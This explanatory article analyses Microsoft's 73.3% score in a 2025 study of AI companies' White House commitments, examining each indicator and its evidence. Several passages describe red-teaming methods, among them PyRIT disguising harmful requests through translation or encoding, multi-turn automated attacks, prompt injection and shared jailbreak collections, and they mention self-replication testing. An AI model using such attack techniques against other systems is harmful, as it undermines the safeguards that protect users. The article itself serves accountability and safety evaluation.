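# Microsoft's score in the 2025 study of how AI companies kept their White House commitments

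## The promises, the study and Microsoft's total

Microsoft earned 22 of 30 possible points, or 73.3%, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). That put it fourth of 16 companies, behind OpenAI (83.3%), Anthropic (80.0%) and Google (76.7%), and above the mean of 53.3%. The promises date from July 2023, when Microsoft and six other companies agreed to eight commitments on AI safety, security and public trust. The four researchers searched each company's own published documents for evidence that it had kept the commitments, so the percentage measures what a company had shown in public, which may be less than what it had done.

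### The eight commitments

The first seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024. The official July text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and the promises in it come down to this:

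1. Red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. Companies would use their own staff and independent experts, and would look at biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the use of tools and physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias.
2. Information sharing with other companies and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, including through a forum for common safety standards.
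3. Model weight security. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run the model. Companies would restrict access to staff who need it, keep unreleased weights in a secure environment and watch for insider threats.
4. Third-party reporting: bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who report flaws, or the inclusion of AI systems in an existing bug bounty programme.
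5. Provenance, meaning watermarks or other attached information that shows when a company's AI made a piece of audio or an image, along with tools for checking.
6. Public reporting on each significant new model: what it can and cannot do, what it is and is not suitable for, and how it fared in safety tests.
7. Research on societal risks, with particular mention of bias, privacy and children.
8. Work on society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer detection, plus AI training for students and workers and help for citizens in understanding the technology.

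The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only generative models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

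The White House set up no mechanism for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. On the day of the first announcement, the Associated Press reported in *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023) that some commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

Microsoft endorsed all eight White House commitments in a statement, *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI*. In a separate document dated 19 July, Microsoft (2023) listed 14 commitments of its own. Some of these, such as red-teaming and provenance, overlap with the White House list. Others are not on it, including support for a licensing regime for highly capable models and a yearly transparency report on how the company manages AI. The 73.3% score covers only the eight White House commitments.

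### The study and its versions

Only two of the study's four authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, were at Stanford, though people often call it a Stanford study. The first two authors, Jennifer Wang and Kayla Huang, were at Brown and Harvard. The four posted the paper in August 2025 and revised it in September. A shortened version appeared on 15 October 2025 in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES).

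Microsoft's score differs between versions of the study. In the text of the September revision, Wang and colleagues put Microsoft at 83.3%, level with OpenAI and Anthropic. The chart of individual scores in the same document gives 73%, and the ticks for Microsoft in the table add up to 22. The reported average of 74.4% for a group of six companies that includes Microsoft also works only with the lower figure. The conference version gives 73.3% in its text too, so the higher figure seems to be left over from an earlier round of scoring. The mean for all companies also varies, from 52% in the abstract on the conference website to 53.3% in the published paper's results and 54% in its abstract.

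### From wording to points

The commitments include no test for whether a company has done enough. The authors therefore divided the text into 30 yes-or-no items, which they call indicators, and linked each one to an excerpt from the White House document. Each commitment has two to seven indicators.

In the main sentence of the seventh commitment, the companies promise to empower trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, advance privacy, protect children and work "to proactively manage the risks of AI". The authors made the first four into indicators and left out the fifth, perhaps because it is hard to say what would count as failing it.

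Even a short excerpt leaves a lot to the scorer's judgment, so the authors also wrote criteria for each indicator and refined them as disagreements came up. For the trust and safety item, a company had to identify such a team and document that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Some criteria are stricter than the promises they measure. The White House text has companies "work toward" sharing information with governments, but to get the point, a company needed a sustained channel for non-public information, and Senate testimony did not qualify.

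For evidence, the authors collected blog posts, technical reports, product policies, safety frameworks and model cards (documents that describe a model and its intended uses). They counted only what a company had deliberately published itself, and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They argued that this rule was fair because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. To supplement their search, they ran a script that asked Perplexity, an AI search service, a standard question about each company for every indicator, and then reviewed the pages it linked to. They stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024.

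Two of the authors independently scored all 480 pairings, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and all four authors settled the rest in discussion. For indicators about a specific model, they looked at one flagship model per company, which for Microsoft was Phi-4, a small language model from December 2024. Every indicator carries the same weight, so one point changes a company's total by 3.3 percentage points.

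### What a 1 and a 0 mean

The authors scored an indicator 1 if they found public documentation from the company that they thought sufficient, and 0 otherwise. A 0 can mean that they found relevant documents but judged them insufficient, or that they found nothing. Neither case shows that the company broke its promise.

This matters because the companies had mostly not promised to publish anything. Wang and colleagues state that the only exception was the sixth commitment, on public reporting. That is nearly right, though under the first commitment the companies also promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in those reports. These two commitments account for ten of the 30 indicators and four of Microsoft's eight zeros. On the other 20 indicators, a company could have done everything it promised, said nothing about it and scored zero. Wang and colleagues accept this, and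 add that a company may have good reasons not to disclose, for example, how it guards its model weights. They still think public evidence is a fair standard for such public promises, and that most companies could disclose more without harming themselves.

A score of 1 also needs careful interpretation, because where the wording was vague, the authors gave credit for constructive steps even if the company was also doing something that worked against the commitment's aim. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the authors note that end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

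A point also doesn't show that the commitment changed anything. The Perplexity query covered what a company had done since the beginning of 2023, half a year before the first signing, so work already under way could count. Before signing, for example, Microsoft had announced that it would mark images from Designer and Bing Image Creator with signed metadata about their origin.

### Microsoft's points by commitment

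The table compares Microsoft's points with the average for all 16 companies. The averages come from the September revision by Wang and colleagues, where the overall mean is a point lower than in the published paper.

| Commitment | Microsoft's points | Microsoft's share | Average share, 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 1 of 3 | 33% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 3 of 4 | 75% | 50% |
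| Model weight security | 2 of 3 | 67% | 17% |
| Third-party reporting | 2 of 2 | 100% | 34% |
| Provenance | 4 of 4 | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | 71% | 64% |
| Societal risk research | 3 of 4 | 75% | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | 67% | 35% |
| Total | 22 of 30 | 73.3% | 52.3% |

The points add up as they should: 1 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 22.

Microsoft stands out most on security. It got two of the three points for model weight security, tying with OpenAI and Anthropic for the highest score, while eleven companies got none. Only OpenAI and Anthropic also got full marks on third-party reporting. Microsoft's four points for provenance distinguish it much less, since 13 other companies also got all four, many of them by default because they make no audio or image models. Red-teaming is the only commitment on which Microsoft scored below average. With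 all three points there, it would have tied with Anthropic for second place.

OpenAI scored 25 points, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22, followed by Amazon and Meta with 20 each. The authors place Microsoft in a leading group of four that scored at least one standard deviation above the mean, a threshold of about 72.8%. With one point fewer, Microsoft would have scored 70.0% and fallen outside the group.

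Fourth place also depends on counting every indicator equally, which gives public reporting, with seven indicators, three and a half times the weight of third-party reporting, with two. If each commitment counts equally instead, Microsoft averages 74% and Google 72%, and they swap places. Google does better on red-teaming, public reporting and societal risk research, while Microsoft does better on the two security commitments, which have only five indicators between them. I would not call either weighting correct, since the White House did not rank the promises.

 

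The six highest-scoring companies were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry association in July 2023, the month of the first signing, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The members average 74.4%, and Microsoft is about a third of a point below the mean. The other ten companies average 40.7% in the published paper, and the best of them, IBM, has 16 points.

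Part of that gap comes from the scoring. The authors accepted membership of the forum as evidence for two of the information-sharing indicators, and Microsoft earned both points that way. But the effect is too small to explain the pattern. If every member lost two points, Amazon and Meta would still have 18 each, two more than IBM.

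## The 22 points Microsoft gained, and the documents behind them

Wang and colleagues published a one- or two-sentence justification and named a source for each point they awarded. Microsoft's 22 points are based on far fewer than 22 sources. One document from October 2023 supports six of the points, and two documents about Phi-4 support another five.

| Evidence | Points | What Microsoft got them for |
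|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's update for the UK AI Safety Summit | 6 | Security of model weights; limited access to weights; setting up a bounty; provenance for images; a tool for checking provenance; work on provenance standards |
| Membership of the Frontier Model Forum and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium | 3 | Sharing information with companies; joining a forum; a forum that shares information on risks |
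| Phi-4 technical report and model card | 5 | Reporting capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses, inappropriate uses and the results of adversarial testing |
| Nine other sources | 8 | Internal red-teaming; AI in an existing bug bounty; provenance for audio; safety research; privacy; protecting children; research on society's greatest challenges; AI training |

Most of these points are justified under the study's criteria. A few probably would not have been awarded if the study had applied those criteria to Microsoft as strictly as it did to some other companies.

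### The update for the UK summit

Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK government asked several leading AI companies to set out their policies in nine areas (*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). Microsoft replied with a 24-page update that marked the White House commitments each section related to. It announced the update in a blog post, *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023), so the 2025 study's researchers had good reason to look there first.

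But Microsoft wrote the update three months after signing the commitments and about 14 months before it released Phi-4, the model on which the study judged weight security. Much of the update also concerns models that Microsoft did not make. Microsoft said it worked closely with OpenAI on the most advanced models, and it advised readers to read the two companies' replies together. At best, the update shows company-wide practices that presumably still applied when Phi-4 was released.

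### Model weights

To get the point for security controls, a company had to describe how it protects the model weights themselves. General good practice in cloud security did not count. Microsoft wrote in the update that it encrypts model weights in storage and in transit "where applicable", and that it uses stricter controls where the risk is higher, as with highly capable models. The footnote to that sentence cites only Microsoft's own list of commitments from July 2023, which is weak evidence of what the company actually does. The sentence still meets the criterion because the study required a public statement about weights.

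The point for limiting access is harder to defend. To earn it, a company had to show that only staff who need the weights for their work can access them, and the authors required the control to be specific to weights. They justified Microsoft's point by saying that the company has strong identity and access control for its "AI technology" and logs access requests to spot anomalies.

Microsoft's update covers access control and logging in separate passages. The first describes identity and access control for its "AI environments", which may well include the systems that hold the weights, though Microsoft did not say so. The logging appears in the next paragraph, on cloud infrastructure, and records requests to enter a datacentre. Just before mentioning it, Microsoft explained that staff with an approved business need get time-limited access to its datacentres, and the footnote on logging links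 to a page about physical access to those buildings.

Wang and colleagues refused this point to three companies with similar evidence:

- Inflection restricted access to data and code, but did not mention weights.
- Anthropic described tools for managing access, but did not specifically state that they restricted access to weights.
- Cohere limited access to cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools to employees who needed it for their role. The authors replied that securing cloud infrastructure is not the same as securing weights.

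Cohere's statement is arguably closer to the criterion than Microsoft's, because it at least ties access to computer systems to a person's job. Google also benefited from a looser reading, getting the point for general access controls on its production services. OpenAI had the clearest case because it described an internal service that manages access to sensitive resources and named model weights among them. Microsoft very likely restricts access to its weights too, but the update does not show it.

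### One bounty, two points

The fourth commitment let companies choose between creating a new bounty, contest or prize and adding their AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme, but the study scored each option as a separate indicator. A company that fully carried out only one option therefore got one point out of two. Google and Meta each got one point because their existing programmes covered AI but they had not set up new ones. Adobe, Amazon and Inflection also got one point each.

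Microsoft got both points, but for the same programme. For the new bounty, the study cites the 2023 update. Microsoft had launched this programme earlier in October at BlueHat, its security conference, with awards of up to $15,000 and the AI-powered version of Bing as the first eligible product (Microsoft, 2023). For the existing programme, the study cites Microsoft's Copilot bounty, but that bounty's page gives the launch date as 12 October 2023 and records a change of scope to Copilot in April 2024. The AI bounty had become the Copilot bounty by the time *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025) announced awards of up to $5,000 for moderate flaws.

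The study counts the bounty as part of an existing programme because it follows Microsoft's general bounty terms, but any new Microsoft bounty presumably would too. The same page contains better evidence, since it tells researchers that reports of flaws in Copilot-related online services go to the separate Microsoft 365 bounty programme. Microsoft also has a bounty page for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for work and school accounts. So the point may be deserved, though not for the reason given. The bigger problem is the rubric, under which Google and Meta lost a point for using only one of two alternatives.

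The bounty also covers less than the White House commitment, which gives "unsafe behaviors" as an example of the weaknesses people should report. In late 2024 Microsoft offered $4,000 to $30,000 for serious security flaws, such as ways to manipulate the model or extract information through it. It did not normally pay for offensive or inaccurate chat responses, which people could report through another channel. The list of eligible products did not include Phi-4, but the study's criteria also allowed a bounty on an AI system such as Copilot.

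### Provenance

Microsoft's points for standards work and for images are well supported. Its work on provenance standards began well before the White House commitments. In 2021 it founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) with Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel and Truepic, and it helped write the group's technical specification. Under that specification, the software that creates an image attaches a signed record of the image's origin and binds it cryptographically to the file. Anyone with a suitable tool can read the record. In the 2023 update, Microsoft reported that Bing Image Creator now automatically disclosed that its images were AI-generated.

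Wang and colleagues awarded the point for a checking tool to Content Credentials Verify, which lets users inspect images made by OpenAI's DALL-E through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They cited the update as their source, but Microsoft did not describe that arrangement there. It mentioned verification tools in general, linked to one, and wrote that it was developing provenance features in Azure OpenAI for its own product teams. The criterion also covers whether the company developed the tool, and in Adobe's results the authors credit Adobe with developing what appears to be the same one.

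For audio, the study cites a 2024 page about the watermark that Microsoft adds to speech from its personal voice feature. One feature is enough because the criterion accepts a watermark on any of a company's publicly available models.

Microsoft would keep its four points despite this, because Phi-4 is a language model and the company could have received all four by default, as IBM and Nvidia did.

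### Membership as evidence

All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum on safety standards because they all belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, set up the consortium alongside the AI Safety Institute, the government's body for testing AI models. Microsoft also belonged to another such forum, the Frontier Model Forum.

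Microsoft's other two points for information sharing depend on the Forum alone. To earn one, a company had to share non-public information about risks, capabilities or attempts to get round safeguards with other companies. To earn the other, it had to belong to a forum that restricts who can join and what members may do with sensitive information. The authors did not think the Consortium met that standard, because they found no sign that its members shared such information. They accepted the Forum on the grounds that it facilitates sharing among companies.

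At the study's cut-off at the end of 2024, the Forum's members had not yet agreed terms for doing this. They signed their agreement in March 2025, according to *FMF Information Sharing*, and the Forum announced it on 28 March. In *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum said it had spent the past year defining what members would share and arranging legal protection for them. It had also tried "preliminary briefings" on lessons from members' publications, such as Anthropic's work on jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) and OpenAI's reports on threats.

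Some exchange took place before the agreement, but the examples came from Anthropic and OpenAI and concerned work those companies published. They are not evidence that Microsoft had shared anything non-public by the end of 2024. Microsoft's 2023 update adds little evidence. It described sharing red-teaming case studies through the Forum and said members were still working out a process for disclosing dangerous capabilities.

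The two points seem easier to justify under the White House's looser wording, in which companies promised only to "work toward" sharing information, through a forum that "can facilitate" it. Later events also support the study's judgment of the Forum. In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum reported that members had shared vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern under the agreement, including collections of jailbreaks. It did not report what each company had contributed.

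### Internal red-teaming

This point required a company's internal red-teaming to cover at least misuse, societal risks and national security concerns. The justification for giving it to Microsoft is that its AI Red Team identifies "safety and security vulnerabilities" in its latest generative models. That doesn't show whether the team looks at all three areas.

Wang and colleagues denied other companies the point because of this same gap. Adobe tested its Firefly image model internally, but the researchers found it unclear which risks the tests covered. IBM recruited staff volunteers for red-teaming and Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises, but the researchers found no evidence that either company's work covered the required areas. Apple and Inflection didn't get the point for the same reason. Amazon and Microsoft both got it with justifications that don't mention those areas.

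The 2023 update fills part of the gap. Microsoft set up the AI Red Team in 2018, and by 2023 the team was testing for prompt injection, where text fed to a model makes it do something its operator did not intend. The team also tested for harmful content, including content that comes up in ordinary use, and for leaks of personal information. These tests cover misuse and at least some societal risks. Biosecurity and cybersecurity come up only in a passage about the outside experts Microsoft was preparing to bring in for highly capable models it might train in future.

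The study also notes, in explaining another red-teaming score, that PyRIT, Microsoft's framework for automating red-teaming, covers a broad range of risks. The authors may have had that in mind when they awarded this point, since the source they cite for it is Microsoft's announcement of PyRIT. If so, they didn't write it down, and a reader who compares Microsoft's justification with IBM's will struggle to see why one company passed and the other failed.

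### Phi-4's documentation

Microsoft earned five points for public reporting. It published Phi-4's benchmark results in a technical report and listed intended and out-of-scope uses in the model card. The most demanding point was for publishing the results of adversarial testing, and only five companies earned it. Microsoft did so by reporting what its red-teaming of Phi-4 had found, whereas Amazon, Google and Meta described their testing without giving the results and scored zero on it.

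The justification for Microsoft's limitations point is odd. To earn the point, a company had to document limitations of its own model. The authors list three for Phi-4: limited skill scope, bias in generation-based benchmarks and the limitations of multiple-choice tasks. At least the last two sound like weaknesses of the tests used to measure models. Apple lost this point because the limitation it discussed was about using language models as graders and wasn't specific to Apple's own models. By that standard, the authors needed a better example from the Phi-4 report to give Microsoft the point.

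### Research, children, health and training

The remaining five points come from the two broadest commitments, on societal risks and society's greatest challenges. The White House did not define what it meant by advancing privacy or protecting children, and Wang and colleagues thought companies and the public were very unlikely to read such phrases the same way. So they credited constructive steps that met a minimum standard. They wanted a consistent baseline and felt they could not defend a stricter standard without further guidance from the White House.

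Microsoft easily meets that standard, though the cited evidence is not always the best available. For safety research, the study cites an announcement of new safety features in the Azure OpenAI service. The criterion allows tools, but Microsoft's 2023 update describes a grant programme that is closer to research. The programme had selected 125 projects at 75 institutions in 13 countries, and its themes included the alignment of AI with human goals. The privacy point also rests on Azure tools, which the study does not describe. In the update, Microsoft gave details that fit the criterion on stored user data, such as customers' right to delete their training data and fine-tuned models at any time.

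Microsoft earned the point for protecting children through a 2024 partnership with Thorn, an organisation that works against child sexual abuse and that the criteria name as a suitable partner. It earned the training point for an AI skills initiative for students and workers and a toolkit for educators. To qualify for that point, programmes had to be open to people without a technical background. Anthropic's courses on using Claude did not qualify because they were not aimed at students, workers or a broader public.

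AI for Health, a philanthropic programme for medical researchers, earned Microsoft its point for society's greatest challenges. Microsoft (2020) announced it on 29 January 2020 as a five-year, $40 million programme, three and a half years before signing the White House commitments. Weeks (2023), who directed its research, counted more than 200 grantees two months before the signing. Much of the programme's early work was tracking and modelling COVID-19. The programme fits the commitment's purpose, and the companies had agreed only to "support" such research, which can include work they were already funding. But the programme was not a response to the commitment, and it was originally due to end in January 2025, within weeks of the study's cut-off.

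## The eight points Microsoft lost, and whether each zero holds

Microsoft lost four of the eight points because it had published too little by the end of 2024. Whether it should have lost another three depends on how strictly one reads the commitment. The last zero, on societal risks, looks like a mistake, because documents that Wang and colleagues cite elsewhere contain the evidence they reported not finding. Microsoft would probably also earn one of the other seven points today because of a 2026 agreement with the US government.

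| Indicator | Companies with the point | Reason for Microsoft's zero | Does the zero hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on societal risks | 7 | No relevant evidence found | No, the Phi-4 documents cover them |
| Reporting safety evaluations | 5 | No results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | Arguable |
| Red-teaming of all the listed risks | 2 | Nothing on self-replication | Yes |
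| External red-teaming | 8 | Unclear whether outsiders had tested its models | Yes, though the scoring was uneven |
| Sharing information with government | 2 | No channel beyond government purchasing | Yes at the cut-off, probably not now |
| Insider threat detection | 2 | No description found | Yes, on the evidence cited |
| Empowering trust and safety teams | 2 | A council, but no empowered team | Arguable |
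| Helping citizens understand AI | 0 | A one-off series | Only on a very strict reading |

### Societal risks

To get this point, a company had to describe its model's effects on societal risks, such as fairness and bias, in a public report. The study's only explanation for Microsoft's zero is "No relevant evidence found." Yet both documents that earned Microsoft its five points for public reporting discuss these risks.

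One is Microsoft's model card for *phi-4*. Microsoft warns there that the model may reinforce demeaning stereotypes and may over-represent some groups or leave others out. It expects the model to do worse with varieties of English that are less common in the training data than standard American English. It cautions that, without further assessment and work to reduce bias, the model may be unsuitable for decisions that affect people's access to housing, jobs or credit.

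The other is the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which includes measurements. Microsoft had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, simulate conversations with Phi-4 and grade the responses for harm from 0 to 7. One test measured whether Phi-4 would continue harmful content. Its responses scored 3 or higher in 3.6% of samples, compared with 1.3% for both Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma. The test covered hateful or unfair content together with self-harm, sexual content and violence, so the figure doesn't isolate bias. But Microsoft also wrote, in a section on the model's weaknesses, that its safety work had reduced how much the model reproduced and amplified biases but hadn't fully resolved the problem.

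Much of the model card is generic, and several of its warnings would fit almost any language model. The researchers might reasonably have wanted something more specific to Phi-4, as they did for the limitations point, but the criterion for societal risks doesn't require that. They also said they had found nothing relevant, not that the evidence was too weak.

The points given to other companies make Microsoft's zero harder to defend. Cohere got this point for publishing its model's results on a test of toxicity and bias. OpenAI got it for assessing CBRN risks and effects on different occupations, which is further from fairness and bias than what Microsoft published. Microsoft should have received the point too. The mistake matters more here than on most indicators because this is one of the few things the companies had promised to publish.

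### Severe risks in the Phi-4 results

The point for safety evaluations required published results on severe risks "such as CBRN and child safety", not only on toxicity and bias. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned it. Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia lost it because they had published safety results but none on CBRN.

Microsoft has a case on child safety. The jailbreak test in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* included simulated conversations about child grooming. Phi-4 gave a response with at least some harm in 7.3% of samples, compared with 11.4% for Gemma, 13% for Llama 3 and over 15% for two Mistral models. The 2025 study also did not require every company to cover both of the risks it named. Its justification for Anthropic's point cites cybersecurity and autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help.

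Microsoft reported one figure for seven topics, including grooming, popular conspiracy theories, violence against real people and attempts to make the model leak its guidelines. A reader can't tell from it how Phi-4 handled grooming in particular. That would be a fair reason to withhold the point, but the study gives a different one.

The White House text is also slightly less strict than the criterion. Companies promised to report the safety evaluations they had conducted, including those on dangerous capabilities where disclosure was responsible. If Microsoft never tested Phi-4 for CBRN risks, it had no such results to report. It may well have run those tests, since it had tested the earlier Phi-3 models for CBRN risks and said it had tested Phi-4 across "dozens" of harm categories. In that case, the zero reflects results that Microsoft did not disclose, perhaps for good reason.

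Microsoft described a similar range of tests for a newer model in the *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026). Its automated red-teaming covered categories such as sexual, violent, hateful and self-harm content, copyright, and susceptibility to jailbreaks. These were only examples, so they don't rule out CBRN tests.

### Which risks the red team covered

Another point required red-teaming of every risk area in the first commitment. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got it. Microsoft lost it because its red-teaming framework, PyRIT, did not cover model autonomy and self-replication.

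PyRIT is an odd basis for scoring self-replication testing, because the risks it covers depend on what the red-teamer asks for. The red-teamer supplies harmful requests, which PyRIT can disguise, for example by translating or encoding them, before sending them to the model under test. In longer attacks, a second model writes each new message based on the replies so far. A scoring component then checks whether the attack worked. A team could use PyRIT to test for self-replication by writing suitable prompts.

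Microsoft's actual tests are better evidence. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company's AI Red Team used the framework on Phi-3 before release. Over six weeks, the team prepared hundreds of prompts and tested various text and vision models across 15 categories of harm. The paper names fewer than half of these categories, including CBRN, cybersecurity, election information, and fairness and bias. Those it names don't include self-replication or control of physical systems, both of which the White House listed.

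The red team tested Phi-4 itself for two weeks, emulating both ordinary and hostile users, and Microsoft retrained the model to address several risky behaviours the team had found. But in the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Microsoft concluded that it needed further red-teaming to look for risks across more scenarios and categories of harm, so it is hard to argue that the testing had full coverage.

A news report from the first anniversary of the commitments supports the same conclusion. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (2024) found that neither Microsoft nor Meta appeared to test for self-replication. Meta replied that it assessed autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication. The article includes no reply from Microsoft.

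This zero holds. The requirement comes from the White House, which explicitly named self-replication. The study was less strict with Anthropic, since the justification for Anthropic's score mentions national security, CBRN, and trust and safety, but not self-replication or tool use. However, Anthropic had published results on autonomous replication, which the study credits under another indicator, and the study cites nothing comparable from Microsoft.

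Microsoft published more about its methods just after the cut-off, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). It credited PyRIT with moving its red team from fully manual work to testing supported by automation, and acknowledged that the number of possible attacks makes adequate coverage difficult. Neither point provides the missing information on self-replication.

### Outside testers

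To get the point for external red-teaming, a company had to describe a structured exercise and what the outside testers did. A bug bounty did not count.

The study bases Microsoft's zero on the company's 2024 *Responsible AI Transparency Report*. Microsoft said in the report that it was building the capacity for external red-teaming, but according to Wang and colleagues, it did not make clear whether outsiders had tested its models. Microsoft had reported being at much the same stage in its October 2023 update for the UK summit.

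The Phi-4 documents don't help. Microsoft calls its AI Red Team "independent" in both, but the team is part of Microsoft, so the word presumably means separate from the people who built the model.

Microsoft's zero is harder to defend when compared with other companies' scores. Eight companies got this point, and for four of them (Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI) the study cites only their participation in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in 2023. The event could not have tested the flagship models of Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI, which dated from 2024. IBM hired an outside company to red-team its Granite model but did not get the point because it had not explained how the testing worked. Inflection and Salesforce also reported external red-teaming and lost the point for lack of detail.

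Microsoft had disclosed less than IBM, so its zero is consistent with the stricter decisions. The study does not discuss whether Microsoft took part in the 2023 event. If Microsoft took part on the same terms as Cohere, it should have received the same credit.

### Sharing information with the government

Only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for sharing information with the government. Both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. Microsoft sells services to the federal government, but the study found no public account of what information it provides through those contracts, and no separate channel for sharing information about its own models rather than the OpenAI models it offers through Azure.

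That decision was fair at the cut-off, and the authors were consistent in requiring a sustained, non-public channel. Inflection, like Microsoft, had written to the UK government before the 2023 summit, and it got no credit for that either.

The position changed on 5 May 2026, when NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that the renamed institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had signed agreements with Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. The agreements cover government evaluation of models before release, further testing afterwards and information sharing. NIST added that developers frequently provide CAISI with versions of their models that have safeguards reduced or removed, which is non-public access.

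MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* links these agreements to those Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024. The study gave those two companies the point for their agreements, so it would be hard to deny Microsoft the same point now.

The agreement might eventually help with external red-teaming as well. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft said it would work with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute to test its frontier models and assess their safeguards. Government evaluators are outsiders, but signing an agreement doesn't show that they have tested a particular model. NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but didn't break the figure down by company.

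### Insider threats

The third commitment includes a programme for detecting insider threats, such as an employee trying to steal model weights. The programme was supposed to match the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets. The study found no description of such a programme for Phi models or Microsoft's AI services.

Anthropic is the only company that earned this point with evidence, and a safety policy that indicated it had an insider risk programme was enough. Palantir got the point by default because the authors did not consider it a developer of frontier models. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce all offer related security services to customers, but lost the point because they had not clearly said that they used these services to protect their own AI.

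Microsoft's datacentre access logs helped it earn a different point. They could also help catch an insider, but a detection programme needs more than logs.

A company of Microsoft's size likely has such a programme, so this zero is probably the weakest evidence of the eight about what Microsoft does. Microsoft may also have given few details for security reasons, though Anthropic's point shows that a company could qualify without revealing how its programme works.

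### Trust and safety teams

The study noted that Microsoft had created a responsible AI council, but found no evidence that the company had given a trust and safety team the resources and authority it needed. Only Google and Inflection earned this point. Google's trust and safety team reviewed products before launch, and Inflection had authorised its safety team to block malicious users.

The White House did not specify a name or structure for such a team, and the authors were flexible about the name when they assessed Inflection, whose team was simply a safety team. Microsoft had several bodies doing related work. In its acknowledgements, the *Phi-4 Technical Report* credits members of the AI Red Team, and a colleague from the Deployment Safety Board and the Office of Responsible AI, with helping to evaluate and improve the model.

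The red team clearly had some influence, because its findings led to further safety training, but this falls short of the authority the criterion requires. The report doesn't show whether the red team or the board could have stopped the release, or how many people worked for them. The zero is defensible on the study's evidence, but a little more evidence could overturn it.

The study may have overlooked the most obvious source on the staffing and powers of Microsoft's safety teams, the company's 2024 *Responsible AI Transparency Report*. In Microsoft's results, the study cites that report only for external red-teaming. For this indicator, it cites a 2023 blog post instead.

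### Public understanding

None of the 16 companies got the point for helping citizens understand AI. The criterion required a sustained initiative that covered AI's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact. Microsoft had a series in which the comedian Trevor Noah discussed how AI might help with global problems, but the authors rejected it as a one-off.

Microsoft had a stronger candidate for this point, the $2 million Societal Resilience Fund it launched with OpenAI to support AI education among voters and vulnerable communities. Wang and colleagues discussed the fund only in OpenAI's results, where they did not award the point because the fund's description covered AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations or impact. The same reasoning would have ruled it out for Microsoft, so the omission did not change the score.

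That reasoning is very strict. The White House text commits companies to supporting initiatives that help citizens understand these four things, but it does not clearly require each initiative to cover them all. It is also difficult to teach voters what AI can do without mentioning its limitations or impact. On a more natural reading, both Microsoft and OpenAI would have a good claim to the point.

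Microsoft has continued to address voters. Its *responsible AI* blog page lists a post from 15 September 2026 about helping people navigate election information in the age of AI. The Trevor Noah series did not meet the study's standard for a sustained initiative, and a single post would not meet it either.

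## How much weight the total can bear

Some of Microsoft's 30 scores look too generous and others too harsh, but correcting them would not remove the total's main limitations. The total combines evidence about very different products, all of it published by Microsoft. It is also a precise figure based on judgments on which the scorers often disagreed. Most of these problems cast more doubt on the 73.3% than on Microsoft's place near the top.

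### Phi-4 and Microsoft's other products

Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship, the model they judged most "salient and/or capable". They did so because the September 2023 wording of the commitments focuses on each company's most advanced model and the July wording names several companies' flagships, and because many companies build most of their AI products on their flagship or its derivatives.

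Neither reason fits Microsoft well. It signed the July version, which gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of the models that new ones would have to surpass. Microsoft made none of these models, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. Its best-known AI products, such as Copilot, also relied mainly on OpenAI's models rather than Phi.

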